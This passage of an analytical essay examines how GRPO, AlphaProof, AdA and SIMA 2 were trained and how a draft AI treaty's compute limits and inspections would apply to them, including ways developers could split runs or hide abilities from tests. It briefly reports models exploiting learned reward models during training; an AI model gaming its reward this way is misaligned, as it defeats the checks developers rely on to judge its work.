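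That could still matter a good deal for long reasoning. PPO usually applies its penalty for drifting at every token, which may discourage long answers, and a value network works less well on an answer that backtracks. A laboratory with plenty of chips could probably have worked around both problems, but a smaller one might have given up.

The base model contributed more than the name R1-Zero suggests. According to the supplement, the model's pre-training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including many written-out solutions, and some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. The base model could therefore already produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. Guo and colleagues attribute the result to the base model's potential, hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough compute.

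Shao and colleagues had found something similar in the mathematics model. GRPO improved its score on a majority vote over several answers, but not the chance that at least one of those answers was correct. The model had become more consistent at finding solutions it could already find. It is unclear whether the same was true of R1-Zero, whose gains were much larger. Shao and colleagues thought their narrow choice of training questions might explain their result.

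Checkable rewards were also essential to R1, unlike the mathematics model. Guo and colleagues chose not to use a learned reward model for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit learned rewards during large-scale training. Mathematics supplied questions with definite answers, but researchers could have known this without building a specialised mathematics model.

General reasoning models would have arrived without GRPO. OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, in September 2024, four months before R1. In the same month as R1, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, presented Kimi k1.5, which learned to reason through a different algorithm that also had no value network. DeepSeek added a cheap published recipe and released the model's weights. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Scientific American, 2025) quotes one researcher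 as saying that R1 had been "quite influential". A halt that kept GRPO out of use would probably have slowed the spread of reasoning models more than their invention.

### Counting the stages under the draft treaty

DeepSeekMath would have been a difficult case for the MIRI draft treaty. The rule of thumb gives the compute for its continued pre-training:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^11) = 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP

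This is about twice the level at which the treaty requires approval. The GRPO stage was far smaller. With 144,000 questions, 64 answers to each and at most 1,024 tokens per answer, the model would have generated no more than 9.4 billion tokens if it went through the questions once. Besides the usual six operations per parameter for training on each token, writing it, scoring it with a reward model of the same size and comparing it with the reference copy take about two each, for a total of 12:

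12 × (7 × 10^9) × (9.4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.9 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about a thirteenth of the reporting threshold, so how regulators treated GRPO would depend on whether they counted this stage alone or added it to the previous one.

| Method of counting | Compute counted for the GRPO stage | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Each stage separately | About 8 × 10^20 FLOP | No report needed, and the developer may use any algorithm |
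| Continued pre-training and GRPO together | About 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run, and GRPO must be on the list of permitted techniques |

A new algorithm would not have been on the list. If regulators had counted the stages together, DeepSeek would have had to use PPO or wait for approval. If they had counted them separately, it could have trained and tested the model with GRPO without telling anyone, although the treaty's restrictions on research might still have applied.

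Neither the draft's definitions nor its article on training specifies whether to add up successive runs on the same model. The definitions treat post-training as a training run of its own, which favours separate counting, but Scher and colleagues write in their overview that the limits apply to "total training FLOP". The definitions also seem to make DeepSeekMath's continued pre-training a form of post-training, since the model had already been pre-trained. In that case the upper limit would be 10^23 FLOP instead of 10^24, and the run would have used about a fifth of that limit.

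Counting each run separately would be easy to exploit. A developer could split the 500 billion tokens into three runs of about 167 billion, each using 7 × 10^21 FLOP, and report none of them. Regulators would need a rule that counts the three as one run.

Counting all the compute ever used to train a model would be too strict. DeepSeek-V3-Base used more than 10^24 FLOP in pre-training alone, so this method would prohibit even the modest changes that the draft's separate post-training limit allows. A more workable rule would add up only the training a model had received since the treaty began. DeepSeekMath's two stages would then count together, while R1's reinforcement learning would count against the post-training limit without its base model's compute.

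Even that rule would leave a gap. If someone had released a suitable mathematics model before the treaty, another developer could skip the continued pre-training, apply GRPO to that model and stay far below 10^22 FLOP. At full speed, the 16 H100 chips that need no monitoring could do the calculations for DeepSeekMath's GRPO stage in about 14 hours.

GRPO's memory saving also matters here, because the draft limits an unmonitored cluster to the memory of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. In a common set-up, each network that the algorithm trains takes about 16 bytes per parameter, and each frozen copy takes two. With PPO, a model, an equally large value network and a reference copy need 34 bytes per parameter, so the cluster could hold a model of at most 38 billion parameters. GRPO needs 18 bytes, which raises the maximum to 71 billion. Both figures leave out the working memory for the text, so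 the real limits would be lower. But developers can save memory by freezing the original weights and training small add-on networks called adapters, as *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) does with GRPO on an open model.

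## AlphaProof and reinforcement learning on formal proofs

DeepSeek could train R1 on mathematics because a program can compare a model's final answer with the known one. Many of the hardest problems ask for a proof, so they have no final answer to compare. When a problem does have a final answer, a model can still reach it by faulty reasoning. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, avoids both difficulties by writing its proofs in a formal language, which lets a computer check each step.

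### Proofs that a computer can check

The language is Lean, in which a user states a theorem and then enters tactics, short commands that each move the proof forward. For example, to prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", one tactic assumes that P and Q are both true, and the next splits the goal into proving Q and proving P. After each tactic, Lean displays the facts established so far and the goals that remain. When no goals remain, a small core program called the kernel checks that the whole proof follows from Lean's axioms. New proofs can build on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and proved theorems.

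This makes a very good reward for reinforcement learning because the check is automatic, it needs no reference solution, and a plausible but wrong argument gets no reward. A proof checker also gives a model much less to exploit than the learned reward models that DeepSeek avoided for R1's reasoning tasks.

However, the kernel checks only the theorem as written in Lean, which may differ from the one intended. A valid proof of the wrong statement would still earn the full reward. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) trained a model on examples of how Lean versions of research mathematics differ from their written sources. On new projects, 39% of the model's theorem statements fully agreed with the project's own version, up from 30% before this training.

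### How AlphaProof learns and searches

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, published the method in *Nature*. At its centre is a transformer with three billion parameters. It takes in the current state of a proof and produces several tactics to try, along with an estimate of how many steps remain. The developers trained it as follows:

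1. They pre-trained it on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, going through the data roughly 50 times.
2. They fine-tuned it on 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib.
3. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It produced many versions of each, about 80 million in all.
4. They had AlphaProof try to prove or disprove these statements, and trained the network on the successful attempts.

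Shortly before the 2024 Olympiad, the translator correctly translated only 60% of a sample of Olympiad problems at the first attempt. These errors did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement that AlphaProof can practise proving or disproving.

The search comes from AlphaZero, the chess and Go program, which spends most of its time on promising moves but returns now and then to neglected ones. AlphaProof does the same with tactics. At each state it tries the tactic with the highest value of

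Q + c × p × √N / (n + 1)

where Q is higher when fewer steps seem to remain, p reflects the network's preference for the tactic, N is how often the search has visited this state, n is how often it has tried this tactic there, and c controls how much it explores. AlphaProof sets Q to 0.99 raised to the number of remaining steps minus one. A tactic with five steps to go therefore gets 0.961, and one with ten gets 0.914.

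Suppose the search has tried the first tactic 96 times and the second four times, and c × p is 0.03 for both. The exploration term adds 0.003 to the first and 0.06 to the second. The totals are 0.964 and 0.974, so the search tries the second tactic next, even though its Q is lower. If the second tactic does badly, its Q falls and the search goes back to the first.

In a proof, unlike in chess, a tactic can split a goal into several parts that must all be proved. AlphaProof works first on the part that looks hardest and judges the whole goal by that part. Lean rejects invalid tactics immediately and computes the exact state that follows from a valid one, so the search never builds on a faulty step. This checking is probably a large part of why tree search works for AlphaProof, while DeepSeek could not make it work for reasoning in ordinary language.

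When AlphaProof can't solve a problem with a long search, Gemini generates hundreds of thousands of variants of it, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original together, which adapts its weights to that problem.

Hubert and colleagues tested the system on high-school competition problems (miniF2F), past Olympiad problems other than geometry, and problems from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates. They compared it with two provers from 2025:

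| System and compute per problem | miniF2F | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview | 80.7% | not reported | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% | not reported | 5.3% |
| AlphaProof, 2 minutes on one chip | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| AlphaProof, 12 hours on one chip | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| AlphaProof with problem-specific training, 500 chip-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

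The miniF2F comparison is rough, because AlphaProof's score comes from a corrected version of that test. The difference on the Putnam problems is too large for such corrections to explain, and it was already present after two minutes of search.

### The 2024 Olympiad

Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July 2024 that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Two independent judges, both mathematicians, gave its proofs full marks. It failed on both combinatorics problems. The two systems scored a combined 28 out of 42, equivalent to a silver medal and one point short of gold.

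AlphaProof relied on experts to translate the problems into Lean by hand. It took two to three days to find each solution, while contestants have nine hours for all six problems. For problems that required finding an answer before proving it, Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof tried to disprove each one within ten minutes. It eliminated 99% and 98% of the wrong candidates for two problems but only 7% for the hardest.

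AlphaProof's network can only propose proof steps and estimate how much of the proof remains, but the system around it depended on Gemini, a general-purpose model, at nearly every stage. Gemini translated the training problems, wrote the practice variants and generated candidate answers.

### What the training cost

Hubert and colleagues give the compute in TPU days, each being one day's work by one of Google's AI chips. For the main reinforcement learning run, the chip was the v6e, which Google rates at about 918 trillion operations per second. If the other stages used the same chip, the conversion is

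FLOP = TPU days × 86,400 × (9.18 × 10^14) × u

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day and u is the fraction of full speed that the chips achieved. Well-run training often reaches about 40%. A search that has to wait for Lean is probably slower, so the table also shows 10%.

| Stage | TPU days | FLOP at 10% of full speed | FLOP at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating problems into Lean | 100,000 | 7.9 × 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
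| Main reinforcement learning | 80,000 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Extra training for one problem | 500 | 4.0 × 10^21 | 1.6 × 10^22 |

Pre-training was smaller. The network's dimensions, which Hubert and colleagues list in their supplement, imply about 1.2 billion parameters in the half that processes the input and two billion in the half that writes tactics. The first half processed about 12 trillion tokens and the second about three trillion:

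6 × [(1.2 × 10^9) × (1.2 × 10^13) + (2 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^12)] ≈ 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Reinforcement learning therefore took roughly five to 20 times as much compute as pre-training, although pre-training usually takes more. A halt on only large pre-training runs would not have affected most of AlphaProof's training.

Whether AlphaProof exceeded the MIRI draft treaty's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP depends on if inspectors count the compute used to search for proofs. The main run updated the weights a million times, using 4,096 examples each time. If every example filled the 1,024 tokens of input that the network took in pre-training, the updates needed about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is within the limit. Nearly all the rest of the compute went into the search. Counting that too would put the run over the limit unless the chips averaged less than 2% of full speed.

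### Later provers and their backbones

Developers of later provers have mostly started from an existing general-purpose model rather than pre-training their own network. DeepSeek built the largest version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model it also used to make R1. Kimina-Prover Preview started from Qwen2.5-72B and Goedel-Prover-V2 from Qwen3-32B, both open models made by Alibaba.

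A general-purpose model can do poorly at formal proofs without specialised training. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-32B solved 14.3% of miniF2F problems with 32 attempts at each. Goedel-Prover-V2, which is built on Qwen3-32B, solved 87.7% with the same number of attempts, after fine-tuning on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics and reinforcement learning in Lean.

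Provers have since reached the top of the main student competitions. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad. Aristotle combines a fine-tuned model and tree search with a component that reasons in ordinary language. Seed-Prover 1.5, a model trained to call external tools as it works, solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, while AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. According to Chung and colleagues, Numina-Lean-Agent builds directly on a general-purpose coding agent.

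General models can also do the part of the work that specialised provers do badly. Liang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro propose intermediate results and a small DeepSeek prover try to prove them. The small prover tended not to use these results when it attempted the main theorem, so the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 for that step. The combination solved five Olympiad problems from a set on which they knew of no reported success by an open prover.

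### What could pass to general-purpose models

Four parts of AlphaProof might be useful in general-purpose models: its search, its reward for proofs that pass a formal check, its method of making practice problems, and the skill it gains from training on proofs.

The search is the hardest part to apply outside formal mathematics, because it depends on exact checks that are impossible for most reasoning in ordinary language. Its use has grown within formal mathematics, but some of the strongest provers don't need AlphaZero's form of it.

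Checked rewards are useful far beyond formal proofs, but R1 showed that general-purpose models did not have to get them from Lean. OpenAI released o1 less than two months after Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, and more than a year before the *Nature* paper explained how AlphaProof worked. Formal checking could still extend such rewards to tasks where comparing answers or running tests is not enough. *Re:Form* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier can prove that a program meets its specification, whereas ordinary tests show only that it works on the cases tried.

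The practice problems may be the most reusable part of AlphaProof. Its developers turned a million problems into 80 million without writing solutions, and the checker filtered out bad proofs. Any language model able to write Lean could practise on such a collection. But a capable general-purpose model had to write the problem statements, so AlphaProof depended on a general model before its problems could help train one.

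Experiments on whether skill at formal proof carries over to informal mathematics give mixed results. Liang and colleagues found that a Kimina prover scored below its base model on MATH and AIME, where problems and answers are in ordinary language. They blame a reward that depends only on whether the final Lean proof succeeds. They think this encourages a model to break a problem into trivial pieces that automatic tactics can finish by brute force, and discourages deeper planning. Their explanation rests largely on examining particular proofs, but the lower scores are still a reason not to assume that skill at Lean improves mathematical reasoning in general.

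Chung and colleagues found a more drastic loss. Qwen3-32B scored 89.4% on a test of function calling, in which a model must issue valid commands to other software. Goedel-Prover-V2, which is Qwen3-32B after further training in formal mathematics, scored almost zero. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 100 examples of using a search tool to find theorems in Mathlib, and its score rose to 83.8%. None of the examples used the kinds of commands in the test. Most of the ability had evidently survived the specialised training, although the model no longer showed it.

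This is a problem for a capability test. An inspector who examined Goedel-Prover-V2 would have found a model that could not operate tools, and might have classed it as narrow. The repair went through the 100 examples 128 times. Even if every example had the maximum length of 16,384 tokens, it would have needed no more than

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (128 × 100 × 16,384) ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP

or 1/250 of the amount at which the draft treaty requires a report. Inspectors would learn more by also testing the backbone, or by trying to restore lost abilities with a little fine-tuning.

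Formal data has helped with ordinary reasoning when researchers used it to train models that check work. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) used formal tools to label individual reasoning steps as right or wrong, then trained models to spot the errors. These models also became better at checking logic and mathematics in ordinary language. Developers can use such checkers to choose among a model's answers or to provide rewards, so formal work could plausibly strengthen a general-purpose model this way.

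Another approach keeps using formal checks while the model reasons. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026) compared a model trained to reason only in ordinary language with one that mixed in formal logic checks. The model with checks solved 243 of 500 mathematics problems and 213 of 500 general problems, compared with 163 and 166 for the model without them. Some of the gain may come from having the checks available rather than from better reasoning by the model itself.

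Transfer between fields of mathematics is easier to find. *OptProver* (2026) further trained an existing prover on optimisation, the study of finding the best value under constraints. The number of problems it solved at the first attempt on ProofNet, a broader undergraduate test, rose from 21 to 31. But ProofNet also uses Lean, so this result shows that the prover improved across more of mathematics, not that it improved at tasks other than formal proof.

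### General models without Lean

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on the year's Olympiad problems, enough for gold, writing its proofs in ordinary language without tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* reports the company's claim that this was a general-purpose reasoning model with no specific training for the Olympiad. An OpenAI researcher said the same reinforcement learning system had helped train ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI ran the test itself, with three former medallists as graders, and did not disclose the cost. Google DeepMind also reached gold that year, with a version of Gemini that worked in ordinary language. A year earlier, it had needed AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 to win silver.

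On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 research mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model produced when it was evaluated on about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, so they are not 722 separate discoveries. OpenAI said a result took, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, which cites *Scientific American*.

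Many of the proofs have yet to pass an independent check. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, and about 42% of the main results had a Lean version by then, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). A Lean version can confirm that a proof is valid, but mathematicians still have to judge whether the result is new and whether the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release did not endorse the proofs, and they want laboratories to stop trying advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026).

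OpenAI is still adding Lean versions to the collection, which suggests that for many results the written proof came before the formal one. If so, general-purpose models have recently led in mathematics, with formal tools used mainly to check their work. However, OpenAI has not named the model, and the release does not rule out that it was trained partly on Lean proofs. Aristotle's gold-level result also shows that a system built around formal proof was not far behind in 2025.

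### If general-purpose training stopped

A halt would cut provers off from new and better general-purpose models, which have driven much of their progress, but provers would still have plenty of room to improve. AlphaProof's developers relied on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from early 2024, and others could repeat their method with much stronger translators and backbones that already exist. Lean would still provide reliable rewards without a new general-purpose model.

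The more serious concern is that a developer could use those rewards to improve an existing general-purpose model and call the project theorem proving. Training heavily on Lean alone would probably not improve the model's general abilities, given what happened to the Kimina and Goedel provers. A developer who wanted broader gains would more likely mix formal proofs with programming, writing and other tasks, as DeepSeek mixed its training data for R1. An inspector could therefore learn a good deal from the training data about whether a project was really about theorem proving.

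AlphaProof's training on single problems would also need its own rule. It changes a model's weights, so it counts as training under the draft treaty, even if the developer deletes the adapted copy after it finds a proof. Training for 500 TPU days on one hard problem could require approval if the chips averaged more than a quarter of full speed. Training for 50 TPU days per problem, which was enough for AlphaProof to solve 45.5% of the Putnam problems, would not require a report. The 16 H100 chips that the treaty leaves unmonitored could do 50 TPU days of computing in about three days.

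As with preference learning, the result of a purpose test would depend on whether regulators considered the product or the research programme. AlphaProof's product is a proof in Lean, which is a very narrow output. But Hubert and colleagues present mathematics as a domain for developing agents that can reason in "complex, open-ended environments", and Google DeepMind's 2024 announcement opened by describing the potential of artificial general intelligence.

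## Agents trained in open-ended simulated worlds: from AdA to SIMA 2

AlphaProof relied on Gemini to write its practice problems, but in a simulated world a program can produce new tasks without a language model by changing the terrain, objects and rules. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, learned on tasks generated this way, and it is perhaps the strongest evidence that a system can become more general without human text. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained it from scratch by reinforcement learning, without documents, recordings of people playing or an existing general-purpose model.

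### How AdA learns

AdA's world is XLand, a 3D simulation containing walls, cubes, spheres and pyramids in three colours. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes the original version, in which a task combines a game, a landscape and any other players. Bauer and colleagues added rules that turn objects into other objects. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might become a purple cube whenever they come close together. The player often can't see the rules, so it has to experiment. Together, these elements allow more than 10^40 tasks, and AdA's training pool contained 25 billion of them.

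In one task, the player has to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. One hidden rule creates the cube when the player brings the right pair of objects together. Another destroys objects the player needs if the player brings the wrong pair together. The player gets several attempts of 10 to 40 seconds each, and the simulation resets the world after every attempt. The player receives a reward only while holding the cube.

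Unlike most agents, AdA can improve at a new task while its weights stay fixed, because it remembers its earlier attempts. Its memory is a transformer that can draw on the last 1,800 steps, or about four minutes of play. During training, AdA had up to six attempts at each task and kept its memory between them. It earned more reward if it used the early attempts to discover the rules and the later ones to apply them. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, or learning to learn. AdA adapts to a new task much as a language model picks up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt.

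Most randomly chosen tasks are too easy or too hard to teach AdA much, so the training software keeps an archive of 1,000 promising ones. It ranks them by how wrong AdA's predictions are at each step:

error = |r + γ × V(next) − V(now)|

Here r is the reward AdA has just received, V is its estimate of the reward still to come, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose AdA's estimate was 10, and it then received 1 and estimated that another 12 was still to come. With γ at 0.99, the error is |1 + 11.88 − 10|, or 2.88. The software averages the errors over the last attempt at a task. If AdA always succeeds or always fails, it can predict the outcome and the error is small. A large error suggests that AdA sometimes solves the task and could still learn from it. As AdA improved, the software selected more complex tasks without anyone planning the progression.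 Agents trained on randomly selected tasks did much worse.

### Unfamiliar tasks and human players

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 tasks from the same software, with landscapes and games that were not in the training set. Extra attempts raised its score on more than 80% of the tasks.

They also designed 30 tasks by hand and compared AdA with 100 people, who had first completed 23 practice tasks. Both improved with more attempts, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as quickly as the people. The comparison may understate what people can do, because the players reported a lag in the controls. AdA solved one task that the people could not, probably because it required very precise handling of objects. The people solved one that AdA could not, in which the player has to bring two objects together without touching either. The solution is to push them with a third object, a situation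 that almost never arises in XLand.

AdA therefore adapts quickly to new combinations of familiar elements, but there is less evidence that it can handle an unfamiliar kind of problem. It also needed 100 billion training steps, which amount to about 420 years of play at 7.5 steps per second. The human players had only a short course in XLand, though they brought a lifetime's experience of objects and tools.

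### What larger models and more varied worlds added

In separate experiments, Bauer and colleagues varied the size of the model, its memory and the variety of its training tasks.

| What varied | Range | Effect on scores in unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 41 million to 533 million parameters | Rose, especially when the agent had more attempts |
| Memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | Rose, especially on the tasks with the lowest scores |
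| Number of training tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | Rose, with a bigger gain for the larger of two models |
| Landscape | One empty room or 4,000 different worlds | In the empty room, scores fell once models passed 112 million parameters; in varied worlds they kept rising |

The landscape result matters most here because it suggests that a larger model helps little without a world complex enough to challenge it. The comparison is confounded, however, because the two groups of agents also initially learned from different "teacher" agents.

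Larger models also had drawbacks. The largest model did worse than a much smaller one when both learned entirely from scratch, and overtook it only when it spent its first four billion steps partly imitating a small trained agent. When the researchers gave every model the same total compute, one with 141 million parameters did best, partly because larger models used more compute to choose actions. The researchers suspected their software handled this step inefficiently. When they counted only the compute for updating the weights, larger models still did better.

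These results resemble growth into generality in one respect, because a model trained from scratch handled unfamiliar tasks better as its developers made it larger and trained it on a wider range of tasks. But all the tasks took place in XLand, with the same few shapes and relations between objects. AdA receives each goal as six numbers, so nobody can ask it a question about another subject. Like ESM3, it became broader within its domain, and the experiments don't show whether it could have broadened beyond it.

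AdA's training was also small by the standards of the MIRI draft treaty. For the version that played against people, the network used about 3.2 billion operations per step to learn and 17.6 billion to act:

(3.2 × 10^9 + 17.6 × 10^9) × 10^11 ≈ 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about a fifth of the treaty's reporting threshold. The figure excludes the computing needed to simulate XLand. About 85% of it went into choosing actions. As with AlphaProof's search, inspectors would get very different totals depending on whether they counted the model's practice or only the updates to its weights.

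### SIMA 2 starts from Gemini

Google DeepMind's later SIMA agents play commercial video games through a keyboard and mouse. The first, from 2024, learned to follow short instructions by imitating people. Its developers trained its language component from scratch, so it understood only the words in the gameplay descriptions.

SIMA 2, which the company presented in November 2025, is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast general-purpose model. Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (*SIMA 2*, 2025) fine-tuned it mostly on recordings of people playing games, and mixed in some of Gemini's original training data to preserve its other abilities. They then used reinforcement learning on game tasks whose completion software could check, for example by reading a message on the screen. The agent receives images of the screen and writes its actions as text, which other software converts into key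 presses and mouse movements.

In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 completed 65% of tasks, compared with 31% for the first SIMA and 71% for people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025). Bolton and colleagues also tested both agents in two games that neither had trained on. In Minecraft, where players mine materials and make tools from them, SIMA 2 succeeded at least some of the time in 26 of 50 types of task, and the first SIMA in two. In ASKA, a game about running a Viking village, SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than the first SIMA's. People who had never played these games completed about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks at their first attempt. The developers think SIMA 2 is approaching the level of these new players but warn against drawing strong conclusions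 from the comparison.

SIMA 2 needed the game training. Without it, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%. But SIMA 2's most striking signs of generality come from its Gemini backbone. It follows instructions in German, Chinese or emojis, although its gameplay data contained only English. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it works out that it should look for a red one. Neither ability is evidence that playing games can make an agent general.

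The game training also left SIMA 2 worse at other subjects. Compared with the original Gemini model, its score fell by 8.4% on a programming test, 15.4% on competition mathematics and 19.5% on graduate-level science. The drop in science is substantial, though Bolton and colleagues call the losses modest. They wanted to preserve Gemini's reasoning, not improve it, so they weren't testing whether games can teach reasoning.

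In its announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind calls the agent a significant step towards artificial general intelligence. If so, the step relied on a general-purpose model from the start. The change from AdA's approach suggests that the company found it quicker to build a capable agent with a language model. But AdA was still improving when its training ended after about five weeks, so the change does not show that AdA's approach had reached its limit.

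### Worlds generated by neural networks

People had to program XLand and every game that SIMA 2 played. A world model, which predicts how an environment will change in response to actions, can replace a hand-built simulation. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates 3D scenes from a description or an image that a person or an agent can then explore using a keyboard and mouse.

Bolton and colleagues used Genie 3 to let SIMA 2 practise without human players. One Gemini model sets a task, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts. After practising in city scenes, it improved on nearly all of the tasks set there and on most of a separate set in natural landscapes. Most of the tasks involved finding and reaching an object, so they covered a narrow range of skills.

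The same method worked in ASKA. SIMA 2 went from succeeding at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks to succeeding at all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced players. However, a Gemini model also supplied these scores, so some of the gain may reflect what that model rewards. Real improvement is more likely given a separate check in which a person gave the instructions. The improved agent got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

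This practice might continue under a halt that left existing models in use, because the developer could use those models to set tasks, generate scenes and score attempts. It would only need permission to keep fine-tuning SIMA 2.

The Dreamer agents rely much less on general-purpose models. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), an earlier Dreamer became the first to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data or a specially designed sequence of tasks. Experienced players need about 20 minutes. The agent learned from up to 100 million steps of play. Its developers used the same default settings as in other domains, so the learning algorithm is quite general, although an agent trained on Minecraft is specialised to that game.

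*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft without playing it. Its developers trained a world model on recorded gameplay, then trained the agent by reinforcement learning inside the model's predictions. In the real game, it became the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning only from recordings, though this does not mean it obtains them reliably. It used a hundredth of the data that an earlier OpenAI agent had used.

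In one comparison, agents trained only to copy human players did better when they started from Dreamer 4's world model than when they started from Gemma 3, one of Google's open general-purpose models. For this narrow job, a specialised model was a more useful starting point than a general one, which goes against the pattern in theorem proving and SIMA 2.

The world model has two billion parameters, and its developers trained such models on 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU v5p chips. At 40% of full speed, 256 of these chips would take about two and a half days to reach the draft treaty's reporting threshold, and 1,024 would take about 15 hours. A world model for a single video game could therefore need approval from inspectors, while AdA would not.

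### Whether reward and a rich world are enough

*Reward Is Enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver, Richard Sutton and two other reinforcement learning researchers, makes the boldest argument for this approach. They propose that an agent could develop every ability we associate with intelligence by maximising a single reward in a sufficiently rich environment. A squirrel that seeks only to avoid hunger, for example, still needs to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels from taking them. If they are right, developers would not need to build perception, memory or language separately, because the agent would acquire whatever abilities earned it more reward. This is a hypothesis, and the paper does not prove that any existing algorithm could do it in a practical amount of time.

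*Open-Endedness Is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a 2024 paper whose authors include two leaders of the AdA project, discusses what would keep such an agent improving. It defines a system as open-ended if its products remain both new and learnable to an observer. Suppose the observer studies the first t products and then tries to predict product number T. The system keeps producing novelty if, for any fixed t, the prediction error eventually rises as T increases. Its products are learnable if, for any fixed T, the error falls as t increases. A ticking clock fails the first condition because later ticks are no harder to predict, and television static fails the second because studying it does not help anyone predict what comes next. The paper does not require open-ended systems to start without human data, and it describes building them on general-purpose models as a promising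 route.

Silver and Sutton developed their case further in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They predict that agents will acquire superhuman abilities mainly from their own experience, and that this experience will eventually far exceed the supply of human data (The Decoder, *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*). Silver sees language models as fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge.

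Peter Vamplew and colleagues objected in 2022, in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough*, that a single number is a poor way to represent several goals. Suppose three plans score 10 and 0, 4 and 4, and 0 and 10 for speed and safety. If the reward is

w × speed + (1 − w) × safety

with w between 0 and 1, the balanced plan always earns 4, while one of the others always earns at least 5. No choice of w makes the agent prefer the balanced plan. A more complicated formula could, but somebody would have to choose it in advance. Vamplew and colleagues favour agents that keep separate scores and can change their priorities without retraining, and they consider single-reward agents more dangerous. Their objection has less force against AdA, which receives a new goal with every task. It is also stronger as an argument that such agents would be hard to control than as proof that they couldn't become general.

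The amount of experience these agents need is a more serious obstacle. AdA needed the equivalent of centuries of play to become good at moving coloured shapes around. A language model gets the results of human experience in condensed form, which it would otherwise have to rediscover. Simulations are fast and need little compute for simple physics and board games, but not for most laboratory experiments or political negotiations.

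A simulation also limits what an agent can learn. AdA failed the pushing task because XLand had rarely required anything like it. Bauer and colleagues found that even showing AdA a person's solution could not make up for the gaps in its training tasks. Generated worlds offer more variety, but they may reproduce the errors of the model that generates them, so an agent could become very good at chemistry that works only in the simulation.

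Sutton himself has doubts about simulated experience. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake" and argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations would need constant updating. Their argument applies to relying on a fixed simulator, but not to learning from reward.

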